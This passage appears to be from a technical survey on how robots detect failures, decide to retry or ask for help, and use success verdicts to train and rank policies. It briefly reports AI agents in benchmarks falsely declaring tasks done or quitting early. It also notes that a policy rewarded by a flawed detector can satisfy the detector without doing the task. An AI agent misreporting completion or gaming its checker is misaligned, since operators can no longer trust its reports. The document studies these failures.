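*R* should include everything a repeat uses up. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured the time and attention used by a robot that succeeded in 79% of its attempts. Each success took 50 seconds of robot time and 2.3 seconds of a person's attention. About a quarter of the robot's time went to returning the arm to its starting position and detecting the outcome, so checks also take time. *A* is harder to measure, because it depends on what happens after the mistake.

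The rule also needs an accurate probability. RoboJev's probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on unfamiliar robots, so a threshold of 0.980 is meaningless there. One solution is to ignore the stated probability and calculate *p* from measured error rates, as in the next example. Another is to try many thresholds on labeled attempts and keep the one with the lowest total penalty. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) did this for a robot that could act or defer. When the penalty for errors was low, the best threshold let the robot act on every prediction. When an error was penalized 20 times as heavily as deferring, the best threshold let it act only if its uncertainty score was below 0.236.

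A program should apply the costs, because language models respond poorly to costs stated in a prompt. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), VLMs chose between acting on their own diagnosis of a failure and asking a person. A fourfold change in the cost of a question had no consistent effect on how often they asked. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) compared a calculated rule with prompts for deciding whether a robot should carry out, question or refuse an instruction. On household instructions, the rule had an average loss of 0.28 per decision, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, including a prompt that stated the costs.

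### When to look again

Return to the charger, with a policy that succeeds in 80% of its attempts and a detector that accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 800 succeed and 200 fail. The detector accepts 760 of the successes and 20 of the failures, so after one positive verdict

*p* = 760/780 = 0.974.

This is just below the bar of 0.980. A robot that could look only once would never seal a box, even one it had packed correctly. Derner found the same problem with coarse confidence estimates. When the estimate came only from a vote over ten sampled answers, which was often unanimous, two of six model configurations never carried out a clear instruction.

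The robot should therefore look again. If the second look is independent of the first, the detector accepts 722 of the 760 remaining successes and 2 of the 20 remaining failures. Two positive verdicts give *p* = 722/724 = 0.997, which is high enough to finish. If the second verdict is negative, *p* falls to 38/56 = 0.68 and the robot should retry.

The same counts give the value of a second look. If an unnecessary repeat counts as a loss of 1, retrying immediately after one positive verdict has an expected loss of 0.97, because the robot would usually be repeating a finished job. Looking again and following the second verdict has an expected loss of 0.18. The second look is worth taking if the look itself adds a loss smaller than the difference, about 0.80.

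More generally, let the detector accept a share *t* of successes and a share *f* of failures. If the robot would otherwise retry, one more look saves

*ptR* − (1 − *p*)*fA*.

If it would otherwise accept, the look saves

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*A* − *p*(1 − *t*)*R*.

With the charger's figures and a penalty of 0.1 per look, one more look is worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.857 and 0.997. The robot should accept above that range and retry below it. If it can look twice more, the range starts lower, because two positive verdicts may raise *p* enough to accept when one would not. This is why the robot should check an attempt even though *p* is only 0.80 before the first verdict.

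Looking again is useful only if some possible result would change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for software agents that can verify stored information before acting on it. The agent should act even after a negative check when the stakes are low, and should not act even after a positive one when they are high enough, unless the check is perfect. In the high-stakes case, a robot would need to find a better sensor or ask a person.

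### Why a second look from the same camera adds less

The figure of 0.997 is right only if errors in the two looks are unrelated. Two pictures taken a second apart by the same camera are almost identical, so if the edge of the box hides the charger in the first, it will also hide it in the second.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, studied this on a mobile robot that searched for doors and signs. Their simpler model gives each new look a weight *w*, which is 0 if the look only repeats an earlier one and 1 if it is fully independent. The updated probability is

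*p*(new) = *w* × *p*(after an independent look) + (1 − *w*) × *p*(before the look).

For the charger, a second positive verdict leaves *p* at 0.974 if *w* = 0 and raises it to 0.986 if *w* = 0.5. The weight must be at least 0.26 for *p* to reach the threshold. In the model, the weight grows with the distance between the two viewpoints and reaches 1 at three metres. Three metres suited doors, and a developer would have to measure the equivalent distance for objects on a table. The robot's planner then compares the penalty for moving to a better viewpoint with the expected penalty for a wrong decision.

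Distance is only a rough guide to choosing a new view, because the view also has to show the fact the robot is missing. Which view shows it depends on the failure. Guan and colleagues compared detectors' errors from four camera angles. When the gripper was still holding the cube in the air, most false acceptances came from an oblique view. When the cube was lying behind its target, most came from a low front view.

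Asking several times about the same images has a similar limit. Suppose a detector accepts 10% of failures on a single check. If every failure has the same 10% chance of being accepted on each check, a majority vote of three checks accepts only 2.8%. If the detector accepts the same tenth of failures every time, the vote still accepts 10%. The vote can even accept more failures than a single check does. If a sixth of the failures each have a 60% chance of being accepted on each check and the rest are never accepted, the vote accepts 10.8%.

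Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, finds that when language models vote on whether to accept answers, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A panel of eight models met this condition on one set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the models, but not on a set of science questions. Voting can therefore help, but a developer has to test it, and the small gain from voting in *FailBench* suggests that any gains for robots will be modest.

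### The retry loop

Suppose the robot now accepts an attempt after a single positive verdict, which is the right choice if *A* is less than 38 times *R*. After a negative verdict, it resets the scene and tries again, making up to three attempts in total. If all three verdicts are negative, it stops and reports the step as unresolved.

On each attempt, one of three things happens:

- The attempt succeeds and the detector accepts it: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%.
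- The attempt fails and the detector accepts it: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%.
- The detector rejects the attempt: the remaining 22%.

If the attempts are independent, the robot rejects all three with probability 0.22³, or 1.1%. It accepts an attempt in the other 98.9% of cases, and 76 out of every 78 acceptances are correct. The step is therefore correctly accepted as done 96.4% of the time, wrongly accepted 2.5% of the time and unresolved 1.1% of the time. In nearly a fifth of the unresolved cases, the last attempt had succeeded, so a person who comes to help may find the job done.

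Iyengar derives the general formula. If *a* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and passes the check, and *s* the probability that it passes at all, the chance of ending with a correct result after up to *N* attempts is

*S* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but leave *a*/*s* unchanged. That ratio is the share of accepted results that are correct, and the loop's chance of ending with a correct, accepted result cannot exceed it.

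The table shows the ceiling for the charger's detector and for a weaker, illustrative detector that accepts 90% of successes and 36% of failures. The weaker detector has the same balanced accuracy (0.77) as the best detector in *FailBench*.

| Detector | Attempts allowed | Truly done | Falsely accepted | Unresolved | Share of accepted results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1 | 76.0% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 2.6% |
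| Stronger | 3 | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Stronger | 10 | 97.4% | 2.6% | Under 0.1% | 2.6% |
| Weaker | 1 | 72.0% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Weaker | 3 | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Weaker | 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% | Under 0.1% | 9.1% |

Retrying unresolved steps gets more of them accepted, but the share of acceptances that are false stays the same. To lower that share, a developer has to improve the policy, the detector or the evidence.

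On a real robot, the share of positive verdicts that are wrong can rise with each retry, because attempts are not independent and later ones come disproportionately from difficult scenes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programs written by language models. If the policy succeeds only 20% of the time in a difficult scene, the stronger detector is wrong 30% of the time when it reports success there. A robot that has failed twice should therefore require more evidence before it accepts the third attempt.

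### Ten steps in a row

Small errors compound when a task has many steps. If each of ten steps is actually completed 96.4% of the time, all ten are completed 0.964¹⁰ = 69% of the time. The table compares this result with those from other ways of judging the steps. It assumes that steps are independent, that the robot stops at the first unresolved step, and that no later step exposes an earlier mistake. Each version that includes a check allows three attempts per step.

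| How the robot judges each step | All ten truly done | Reported finished, but at least one step is not | Stopped at an unresolved step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 11% | 89% | 0% |
| Weaker detector, one look | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| Stronger detector, one look | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Stronger detector, two independent positive looks | 79% | 2% | 19% |

Even the weaker detector more than triples the chance of finishing the task compared with no check. But with this detector, more than half of the robot's reports that it has finished are wrong.

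Requiring two positive looks rejects more good attempts, so the robot stops more often, but it almost eliminates false reports. It also makes extra retries more useful. With up to five attempts per step, the robot completes all ten steps 96% of the time if it requires two positive looks, but only 77% of the time if it requires one, and allowing more attempts would not raise the 77%.

Checking without retrying can be worse than not checking. If the robot stops at the first reported failure, it actually completes all ten steps only 6% of the time with the stronger detector, compared with 11% without a check, because false reports of failure stop tasks that were going well.

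### Abandoning an attempt that looks likely to fail

A robot can also save time by abandoning a doomed attempt early, but it risks abandoning some attempts that would have succeeded. *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks* (Watson and Correll, 2023) models when the time saved is worth that risk.

Their model assumes that the robot can reliably tell at the end of an attempt whether it succeeded, and that a less reliable signal is available earlier. It also assumes that every failure is recoverable and that the robot can restart as often as necessary. In the model, each attempt has the same chance of success, and successes, failures and alarms each have their own average time.

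Let *p* now be the chance that an attempt would succeed if left alone. A success takes *t*(S) seconds on average and a failure *t*(F). Without a monitor, the expected time until the first success is

*T* = *t*(S) + *t*(F) × (1 − *p*)/*p*,

where (1 − *p*)/*p* is the expected number of failures along the way.

A monitor stops a share *h* of the failing attempts and a share *m* of the attempts that would have succeeded, after *t*(N) seconds on average. To find the new expected time, Watson and Correll divide the average time per attempt by the probability that an attempt ends in success. (Their printed formula leaves one kind of failure out of this probability, apparently by mistake.) Rearranged, their model implies that the monitor saves time when

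*t*(N)/*t*(F) < (1 − *p*)(*h* − *m*) / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*h*).

If the monitor never stops a good attempt, *m* is zero and the right side equals 1, so any alarm that comes before the failure saves time. If it stops some good attempts, the alarm has to come earlier to save time, especially when the policy succeeds often. For example, suppose a monitor stops 80% of failing attempts and 10% of good ones. If the policy succeeds on 50% of attempts, the alarm has to come within the first 78% of the time a failure takes, and this falls to 41% if the policy succeeds on 90%.

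For example, suppose successes and failures both take 60 seconds and half of the attempts succeed. Without a monitor, the robot needs 120 seconds on average to succeed. A monitor that raises alarms after 20 seconds reduces this to 93 seconds, but the same monitor raising them after 50 seconds increases it to 123. The formula also requires the average alarm to come before the average success.

Watson and Correll tested the model on a robot arm that inserted a 36 mm bearing into a tight hole. The arm twisted the bearing, lifted it a millimetre and pressed down, repeating this up to six times. They shifted the starting position at random to imitate errors in perception, and about half the attempts failed. At the end of each attempt, the height of the hand showed whether the bearing was in place.

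A neural network predicted the outcome of an attempt from the last seven seconds of force and torque readings. The robot abandoned the attempt when the network predicted failure with more than 90% confidence. The researchers had trained the network on 250 attempts that the robot ran to the end, because nobody can know whether an attempt stopped early would have succeeded.

In 120 runs with each method, the average time to success fell from 101.6 to 83.4 seconds, or by about 18%. The model's predictions were within 3% of the measured times. The size of the saving is less certain, because times varied widely between runs. A rough 95% interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, extends from 4 seconds slower to 41 seconds faster. However, after leaving out runs that succeeded on the first attempt, the researchers found a clear difference between the two distributions of times.

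None of the insertions jammed or damaged anything. The formula does not apply if an attempt can leave the robot unable to restart. Watson and Correll suggest that early stopping might also prevent some jams, but they did not test this.

The assumption that a fresh attempt is as likely to succeed as the last one also matters. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show that a monitor with 90% accuracy can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the fresh attempt succeeds in the time left. These figures arise, for instance, if half of the attempts would succeed and the monitor misjudges 10% of those and 10% of the rest. It then stops half of all attempts, including some that would have succeeded, which lowers the success rate by 5 points if fresh attempts never succeed. If they succeed 80% of the time, they add 40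 points, for a net gain of 35.

In experiments with software agents, restarting at one fixed point appeared to raise one model's score by 2.3 points, but the gain came from a single failed attempt. The same method lowered another model's score by 42 points. A developer should therefore measure how often restarts succeed before letting alarms trigger them.

### Reversible and irreversible steps

Retrying works best when the robot can undo its mistakes, since a single irreversible one can put the goal out of reach. Patra, Mason and colleagues (2020) note in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* that one earlier robot planner, which alternates between planning and acting, is sure to find a solution if one exists and its actions are reversible.

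A robot can also get evidence by asking a person, and the same comparison of costs applies. In Pathak and Krishna's example, a correct repair after a failure costs 1, a wrong one adds 10 and a question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time. Asking then has a lower expected cost than relying on the robot's own diagnosis if that diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If a question costs 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

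A retry should also differ from the attempt that failed. The written instructions for a robot agent in *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026) require it to use what it observed to change the next attempt. The agent may give up only if the task is impossible, or if several substantially different attempts have failed in the same way and no safe option remains. It may not give up just because it is uncertain or has missed a single grasp.

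The table combines these rules. A step belongs in the right-hand column if the next action is irreversible, like sealing the box, or if repeating the step could do lasting damage, like dropping an extra cube into the bin.

| Situation | The robot can undo and repeat the step | An irreversible action or lasting damage is possible |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *R*) and another look would cost more than it saves | Finish or go on | Go on, if *A* and *R* include the lasting damage |
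| Another look could change the decision and costs less than it saves | Look again, preferably from another viewpoint | Hold still and look again, with a different sensor if possible |
| No available look could change the decision, and *p* is below the bar | Retry | Ask a person before going on or repeating the step |
| The attempt has clearly failed and attempts remain | Retry with a change | Retry only if the scene is recoverable and a repeat is safe |
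| A monitor predicts failure during the attempt | Abandon the attempt if the time condition holds and restarts usually work | Pause if that is safe, then look; the time condition does not apply |
| No attempts remain | Stop and report the step as unresolved, or ask for help | Stop before the irreversible action and ask for help |

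## Retrying, giving up and asking for help

A robot that decides to retry must still work out what to do differently. If the first attempt disturbed the scene, repeating the same movement may work worse than it did before. Without a limit on retries, the robot may also keep failing without anyone knowing that it needs help.

### What a retry has to do

Suppose a robot has tried to put a mug on a coaster and the detector reports a failure. A proper retry has four steps:

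1. **Establish the present state.** The robot takes new images and checks where the mug is, whether the gripper is empty and whether anything else has moved.
2. **Undo what the attempt changed.** The robot stands the mug up if it has tipped over, moves displaced objects back and returns its arm to a suitable starting pose.
3. **Change something relevant.** If the mug landed 2 cm too far left, the robot corrects its aim. If the mug slipped out of the gripper, it changes the grasp.
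4. **Record the attempt and count it.** The record includes what the robot tried and what happened, and the count brings the robot closer to a limit.

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds the first step into its instructions for AI agents that control simulated robots. When an agent's history becomes too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Before moving again, it must take a new image and read the gripper's position. If these disagree with the summary, the agent must trust the new observations.

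An experiment in *Practice Is Not Free* shows why the second step matters. A small robot arm practised putting a cube in a tray and taking it out. The policy for putting the cube in worked when run alone, but failed all five times in continuous practice. Each attempt started wherever the arm had stopped, while every demonstration had started from one fixed pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts solved the problem.

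A simulator can undo an attempt perfectly, so tests in simulation give an idea of how much this step could help. In *RoboARC*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 15 puzzles, such as separating interlocked parts, with only camera images and the robot's own sensor readings. It solved 24% of them without resets and 42% when it could return the scene to its starting state. Real robots rarely have a perfect reset, and part of the gain may come from being free to experiment.

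The record matters because an agent can't deliberately vary a method it doesn't remember. In *Learning from Physical Experience*, GPT-6 Astra controlled a real robot that had to pick up a cable tie, a key or a hex key. It succeeded in none of nine trials without a memory of its earlier actions and their results, and in eight of nine with one. With the same kind of memory, Claude Opus 5.5 improved from zero to four successes, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from one to zero, which suggests that a record helps only a model that can learn from it.

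### Changing the right thing

An unchanged retry tends to fail again if the cause of the failure is still there. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes an example from a simulated task of stacking a red cube on a green one. Between trials, an AI coding agent studied images and logs, then rewrote the program that controlled the arm.

In version 17, the agent changed the program to try again whenever a grasp failed. Both attempts aimed 1.5 cm to the same side of the cube's estimated position. The retry ran in about 20% of episodes, and the robot succeeded in 6 of 10 episodes, down from 8 of 10 before the change. That drop could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The agent concluded that a second approach from the same angle and depth would reproduce the first miss.

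Version 18 therefore removed the offset on the second attempt. The robot missed fewer grasps but succeeded in only 76% of episodes, compared with the roughly 85% the agent had expected. The program used the same offset to aim at the green cube, so changing it for the grasp also moved the placement target by 1.5 cm. Version 19 gave the two movements separate offsets, and success rose to 83%. These differences are small, so the example is better evidence of how retries go wrong than of how much varying them helps.

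A change also has to address the actual cause. Earlier in the same project, the agent rewrote the arm's movements six times, and the robot kept missing by 5 to 8 cm. The agent eventually reasoned that, since changing the movements hadn't helped, the error probably came from the vision software. It found two mistakes in how the program converted image positions into positions in space. Correcting them reduced the error to less than 2 cm.

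Some failures have no lasting cause. Kumar notes that the agent kept adjusting settings to prevent missed grasps that depended on where the cube happened to start. After such a failure, repeating the same attempt from a properly restored scene may work as well as varying it. Scattered misses suggest this kind of chance failure, whereas repeated misses in the same direction suggest a systematic error.

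### Where retries land

Sharma and colleagues tracked retries across 22 simulated tasks, including assembly, household and laboratory work. They tested four AI agents, two of them with two interfaces. One interface showed camera images with depth, and the other added a 3D workspace where the agent could preview a gripper pose.

They sorted failed tries by cause. A near miss is a sound plan carried out too imprecisely, such as a beam that ends up within 25 mm of its target but outside the 0.6 mm tolerance. A wrong approach is a plan that couldn't have worked, such as reaching for a cup from above when the arm can't get there. The table shows what happened on the next try.

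| Agent and interface | Success after a near miss | Another near miss | Success after a wrong approach | Another wrong approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 3D | 9% | 66% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5, 3D | 12% | 67% | 15% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, images | 27% | 56% | 14% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 3D | 37% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, images | 26% | 52% | 24% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3D | 33% | 50% | 22% | 48% |

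In every row, a retry most often ended in the same kind of failure. For most agents, a near miss was easier to correct than a wrong approach. No agent succeeded on the next try after misunderstanding the scene and going for the wrong object, but each agent had only 5 to 14 such retries.

Retries also succeeded less often than first tries. With the 3D interface, GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of all subtasks on the first try. No agent attempted more than 82% of the subtasks, so it succeeded on the first try in at least 41% of those it attempted. Its retries succeeded about 27% of the time, based on an average of the table's figures weighted by how common each kind of failure was.

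The drop may occur because the agent repeats its mistake or because the subtasks that need a retry are harder. The data don't separate the two, but either one makes it wrong to treat attempts as independent.

The charger example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The policy succeeded in 80% of its attempts, and the robot could try three times. Suppose that an attempt after a real failure succeeds only 30% of the time. This figure is illustrative, but it is within the range that Sharma and colleagues found after near misses.

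| Result | Independent attempts | 30% success after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Step truly done | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| Step falsely accepted | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Step unresolved | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Share of acceptances on the third attempt that are false | 2.6% | 18% |
| All ten steps of a task truly done | 69% | 28% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the lower success rate of the retries.

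Attempts aren't always this dependent. In *Practice Is Not Free*, the robot put the cube in the tray in 28 of 47 attempts overall (60%) and in 8 of the 13 attempts that came right after a failure (62%). The arm returned to its starting pose each time, and many failures left the cube beside the tray, so the next attempt probably began from a somewhat different position. A previous failure could still have a moderate effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the 13 attempts runs from 36% to 82%.

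A developer should therefore test the robot itself, comparing its success rate after a failure with its rate on first attempts. A person or another reliable check should determine each outcome, because a detector that wrongly reports failures would count some finished jobs as failed.

### How many attempts to allow

More attempts usually help, but later attempts help less. With the 3D interface, GPT-6 Astra's success rate on all subtasks rose from 34% after one try to 43% after two, and to 50% after five or more.

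How much retrying helps also depends on the agent, so a retry limit that suits one agent may waste time for another. If the result of each try depended only on the kind of failure before it, three more tries after a wrong approach would lead to success about 55% of the time for GPT-6 Astra with the 3D interface, but only about 7% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Practice Is Not Free* compared two rules on the cube task, using the same policies for both. Under the feasibility rule, the robot attempted whichever movement was possible and called a person only when the cube was in neither the tray nor its marked area on the table. Under the other rule, it also called a person after two failures in a row.

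| Measure | Feasibility rule | Limit of two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Robot time | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Successful attempts | 37 of 47 (79%) | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Execution time spent on failures | 27% | 36% |
| Human interventions | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 seconds | 10.4 seconds |

The limit looks worse on every measure, but the differences in success rate and in time lost to failures were not statistically significant. Most of the extra human time was also not due to stops caused by the limit, which accounted for 0.8 of the 10.4 seconds. People spent 7.1 seconds retrieving cubes that the robot had knocked out of reach, which could have happened under either rule.

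The limit had little chance to help because long runs of failures were rare. Under the feasibility rule, the robot never failed more than twice in a row. A robot can still need a limit, however. In an earlier session with the same arm, the robot failed twice to take the cube out of the tray, hovering 1 to 2 cm above it each time. Its program had no other action available in that state and would have repeated the 48-second attempt indefinitely.

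Separate limits make sense for repeating one approach and for the step as a whole. The limit on one approach can be low, perhaps two or three attempts, because the same kind of failure tends to recur. The limit on the whole step can be higher, but it should leave enough time for the rest of the task.

### Why agents give up

Agents in *RoboARC* often spent much of their time on a single step. Seven coding agents tried to solve the benchmark's 90 simulated puzzles, usually with a limit of about three hours. In a sample of 486 failed runs, the agents made a median of 12 failed attempts at the step where they stopped. One agent spent 89% of its run on 28 failed attempts to snap a lampshade onto its base.

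In about 40% of the 2,214 failed runs, the agent used up its time or another budget, and in an estimated 39%, it gave up. The researchers read 271 of the runs in which an agent gave up and classified them by reason. The categories included a shortage of time, having no new approach, judging the task infeasible and believing the task was already done.

About 72% of the agents that gave up cited time. Almost all the others had no new approach or judged the task infeasible. These three reasons covered 99% of cases, so at most about 1% gave up because they believed the task was done. The 72% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers checked for time before the other two reasons and counted only one reason per run.

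Some agents stopped earlier than they had to. Of the agents that cited a shortage of time, 15% had more than an hour left. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each still succeeded after minute 160 in 11 to 15 of their 270 runs per test condition.

The written rules in *Learning from Physical Experience* allow giving up only as a last resort, so they would forbid many of these decisions. The agent may not give up for reasons such as a poor view, an apparent limit to the arm's reach or the effort already spent. If any safe strategy remains, it must try again with a meaningful change, such as a different viewpoint, approach, grasp point or arm. A separate limit ends each trial after 100 decisions.

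These rules suit an experiment in which another trial does little harm and a person supervises the robot. On a production line, they could make a robot keep retrying for too long while other work waits. The rules' contribution to the robot's success is also unknown, because the researchers didn't test them separately.

Rules for giving up also don't help when an agent wrongly believes it has finished. In *RoboARC*, agents falsely claimed success in only about 0.8% of the runs they ended themselves. False claims were much more common in *RoboARCade*, where agents ended 15 to 34 trials in each set of 110 by wrongly declaring the task done, and only 1 to 6 by saying they couldn't do it.

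The tasks may explain the difference. Failed runs in *RoboARC* typically stopped after a fifth of the stages, when the puzzle was obviously unsolved. Many failures in *RoboARCade* were near misses of a few millimetres, which are easy to mistake for successes. A retry limit can't catch these failures, because the agent doesn't count them as failed attempts.

### When to ask a person

Robots have long had fixed rules for when to call a person. *Practice Is Not Free* attributes its limit of two failures to Leave No Trace, a 2018 method that let a robot try a set number of times to restore the scene before a person had to do it.

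KnowNo, a method from 2023, is a common starting point for newer work on robots that plan with a language model. The model generates several possible next steps and gives each a probability. Conformal prediction, the method described earlier for setting alarm thresholds, then determines which steps are plausible enough to keep. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. A robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave might ask which of two bowls the person means. KnowNo addresses what to do next and doesn't by itself detect that a movement has failed.

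After a failure, the decision depends on how much a person's help would improve the next attempt. *Practice Is Not Free* expresses this as a comparison. Let *p*(now) be the chance of success if the robot retries immediately and *p*(fresh) the chance after a person has restored the scene. Let *V* be the value of a success in seconds of robot time, *h* the time a person needs, and λ the value of a second of human time relative to robot time. The robot should ask when

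(*p*(fresh) − *p*(now)) × *V* > λ*h*.

On this robot, a success was worth 50 seconds and a requested reset took 8.8 seconds. If both kinds of time are equally valuable, asking for help is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. The researchers applied this rule to their recorded attempts and found ten moments where the robot could have asked. The estimates showed no benefit from a reset at any of them, so the rule would never have asked for help. The robot has not yet run with the rule.

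The result would be different for a robot that keeps repeating a wrong approach. If an immediate retry succeeds 2% of the time and a person's help raises this to 60%, asking is worthwhile even if a second of human time counts as three seconds of robot time.

### When to call a stronger model

A robot can also ask another AI model for help. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (Sun, Li and Tian, 2026) combines a fast policy, π₀.₅, with GPT-6 Astra, which is slower and more expensive. A small network uses the activations that π₀.₅ already computes to estimate whether the policy needs help.

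To train the network, the researchers saved moments from simulated attempts and let π₀.₅ continue from each one several times. The share of continuations that failed became the correct answer. If π₀.₅ failed in four of five, for example, the network should give a help score of 0.8. The system works as follows:

1. The network gives a new help score each time π₀.₅ plans, which is every five actions.
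2. The system calls Astra if at least four of the last five scores are above a threshold, or if a single score is above a higher one.
3. The system deletes the remaining actions that π₀.₅ had planned. Astra receives camera images, the instruction, the robot's state, the policy's latest proposal and a history of the attempt.
4. Astra either returns control immediately or sends 30 to 50 small corrections, then looks at the scene again.
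5. When Astra returns control, π₀.₅ makes a new plan from the current state.

In 200 simulated episodes, π₀.₅ succeeded 95.5% of the time on its own and 97.5% with Astra available. The difference is four episodes, which could be due to chance. The system called Astra in 61 episodes, but Astra moved the robot in only 13 of them.

The researchers also tested whether the calls for help were necessary by letting π₀.₅ continue alone. Starting from the first call in an episode, it succeeded in 78% of continuations, and in 96% on one set of simple tasks, so it would usually have succeeded without help. Starting just before Astra's first movement, it succeeded in 51%.

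The network made some unnecessary calls to Astra but apparently missed few necessary ones. All 139 episodes without a call succeeded, as did all 48 in which Astra returned control without moving the robot. Letting Astra decline to intervene therefore corrected most of the unnecessary calls, although each one still took time. Across all episodes, the average speed fell from 8.3 to 2.6 actions per second.

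It is less clear whether Astra's movements helped. Based on the totals, 8 of the 13 episodes in which it moved the robot succeeded. At a 51% success rate, π₀.₅ alone would have completed between six and seven of them. The task-by-task results include one episode that Astra rescued after π₀.₅ had failed in all five continuations, and one that Astra lost although π₀.₅ had succeeded in all five. A developer should therefore compare the helper with the policy from the same starting points, because a helper that is stronger overall may still do worse from a particular state.

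Returning control to the robot needs as much care as calling for help. In one session reported in *Practice Is Not Free*, the robot began two attempts while a person was still moving the cube, and the researchers had to discard both. After any help, the robot should wait for a signal that the helper has finished, then look at the scene again before it moves.

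## Using verdicts to train and rank robots

A verdict can decide a robot's next move. Developers also gather verdicts on hundreds or thousands of attempts to choose training data, compare policies and reward a policy as it learns. *FailBench* notes that developers typically treat these verdicts as ground truth.

Wan and colleagues, in their September 2026 survey, distinguish four uses of a verdict and what an error costs in each.

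| Use | Where the attempts come from | Cost of a wrong verdict | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | A fixed collection, recorded without the detector | The policy imitates a failure, or loses a good example | A low average error, measured separately for false successes and false failures |
| Ranking policies | Test runs of finished policies | The developer installs the wrong policy | A low average error and accurate probabilities |
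| Rewarding a policy | A policy that training pushes towards high scores | The policy satisfies the detector without doing the task | No kind of failure that it reliably accepts |
| Gating actions | A running robot, with milliseconds per verdict | Damaged hardware | No kind of failure that it reliably accepts, and high speed |

A detector with a moderate error rate may be good enough for filtering data or ranking policies, because nothing steers the attempts towards the cases it gets wrong. But when a developer uses it for rewards or as a gate, reliably accepting even one kind of failure can make it useless.

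### False successes in training data

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded attempts, so developers try to keep only the successful ones. If a detector wrongly accepts a failed attempt, it enters the training data as a good example. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* points out that the policy then learns to imitate the attempt without any signal that it ended badly.

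Filtering training data by success verdicts works worst on the tasks where the robot most needs to improve, because more of those verdicts are wrong when the robot rarely succeeds. If a detector accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures, failures make up 5% of the data it keeps when the robot succeeds 80% of the time, but 47% when it succeeds 20% of the time.

The failures that a detector wrongly accepts tend to resemble successes, such as a peg standing beside its hole, so they are not a random sample of all failures. Joint readings alone may not be enough to detect them.

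Simulated data has a similar problem. Wan and colleagues describe MimicGen, a program that adapts a few human demonstrations to new object positions, runs thousands of simulated trials and keeps those that pass the task's checker. If the checker is defective, MimicGen also keeps any trials that pass only because of the defect.

Some systems, such as RoboCat, repeat a cycle of practising a new task, selecting attempts with a verifier and training on the selection. If the verifier wrongly accepts a failed attempt in one round, that kind of failure could become more common in the next.

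### AutoEval: ranking policies unattended

Testing a policy on a physical robot normally requires a person to watch each attempt, score it and put the objects back. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automated this work for a robot arm in three scenes, with a drawer, a toy sink and a cloth.

For each scene, researchers labeled about 1,000 images and fine-tuned a VLM with 3 billion parameters to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" They used a detector only if its accuracy exceeded 95%. After each attempt, the detector checks the final image and a separate policy resets the scene. If repeated resets fail, the system messages a person. In one 24-hour run, the robot made about 850 attempts and needed help three times.

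The researchers compared AutoEval with human-run evaluations of six policies on five tasks, with 50 attempts by each policy at each task. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Simulation was less reliable. One policy, Open π₀, put a toy eggplant in a basket in 45 of 50 simulated attempts but in only 7 of 50 real ones.

The published counts suggest that AutoEval was slightly more likely than human evaluators to record a success. It recorded 408 successes in 1,500 attempts, while they recorded 379. AutoEval's count was higher for 10 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, lower for 2 and the same for 18. The largest gap was in cloth folding, where AutoEval recorded 12 successes for Open π₀ and the human evaluators recorded 3. This difference moved the policy from fourth place to second on that task.

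*FailBench* points out that the comparison tests the whole system and does not isolate the detector. Other parts of the system can distort the scores too. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts at putting the eggplant in the sink and found three false successes, which they attribute to failed resets. Presumably the eggplant was still in the sink from the previous attempt. The robot's motors also overheated after about eight hours, which lowered its success rate, so a policy tested then would have looked worse than it was. The researchers now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

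The correlation is high partly because the policies differed so much. By human count, the worst opened the drawer in 0 of 50 attempts and the best in 40. As with simulated checkers, a lead of two or three attempts is weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

### From a verdict to a reward

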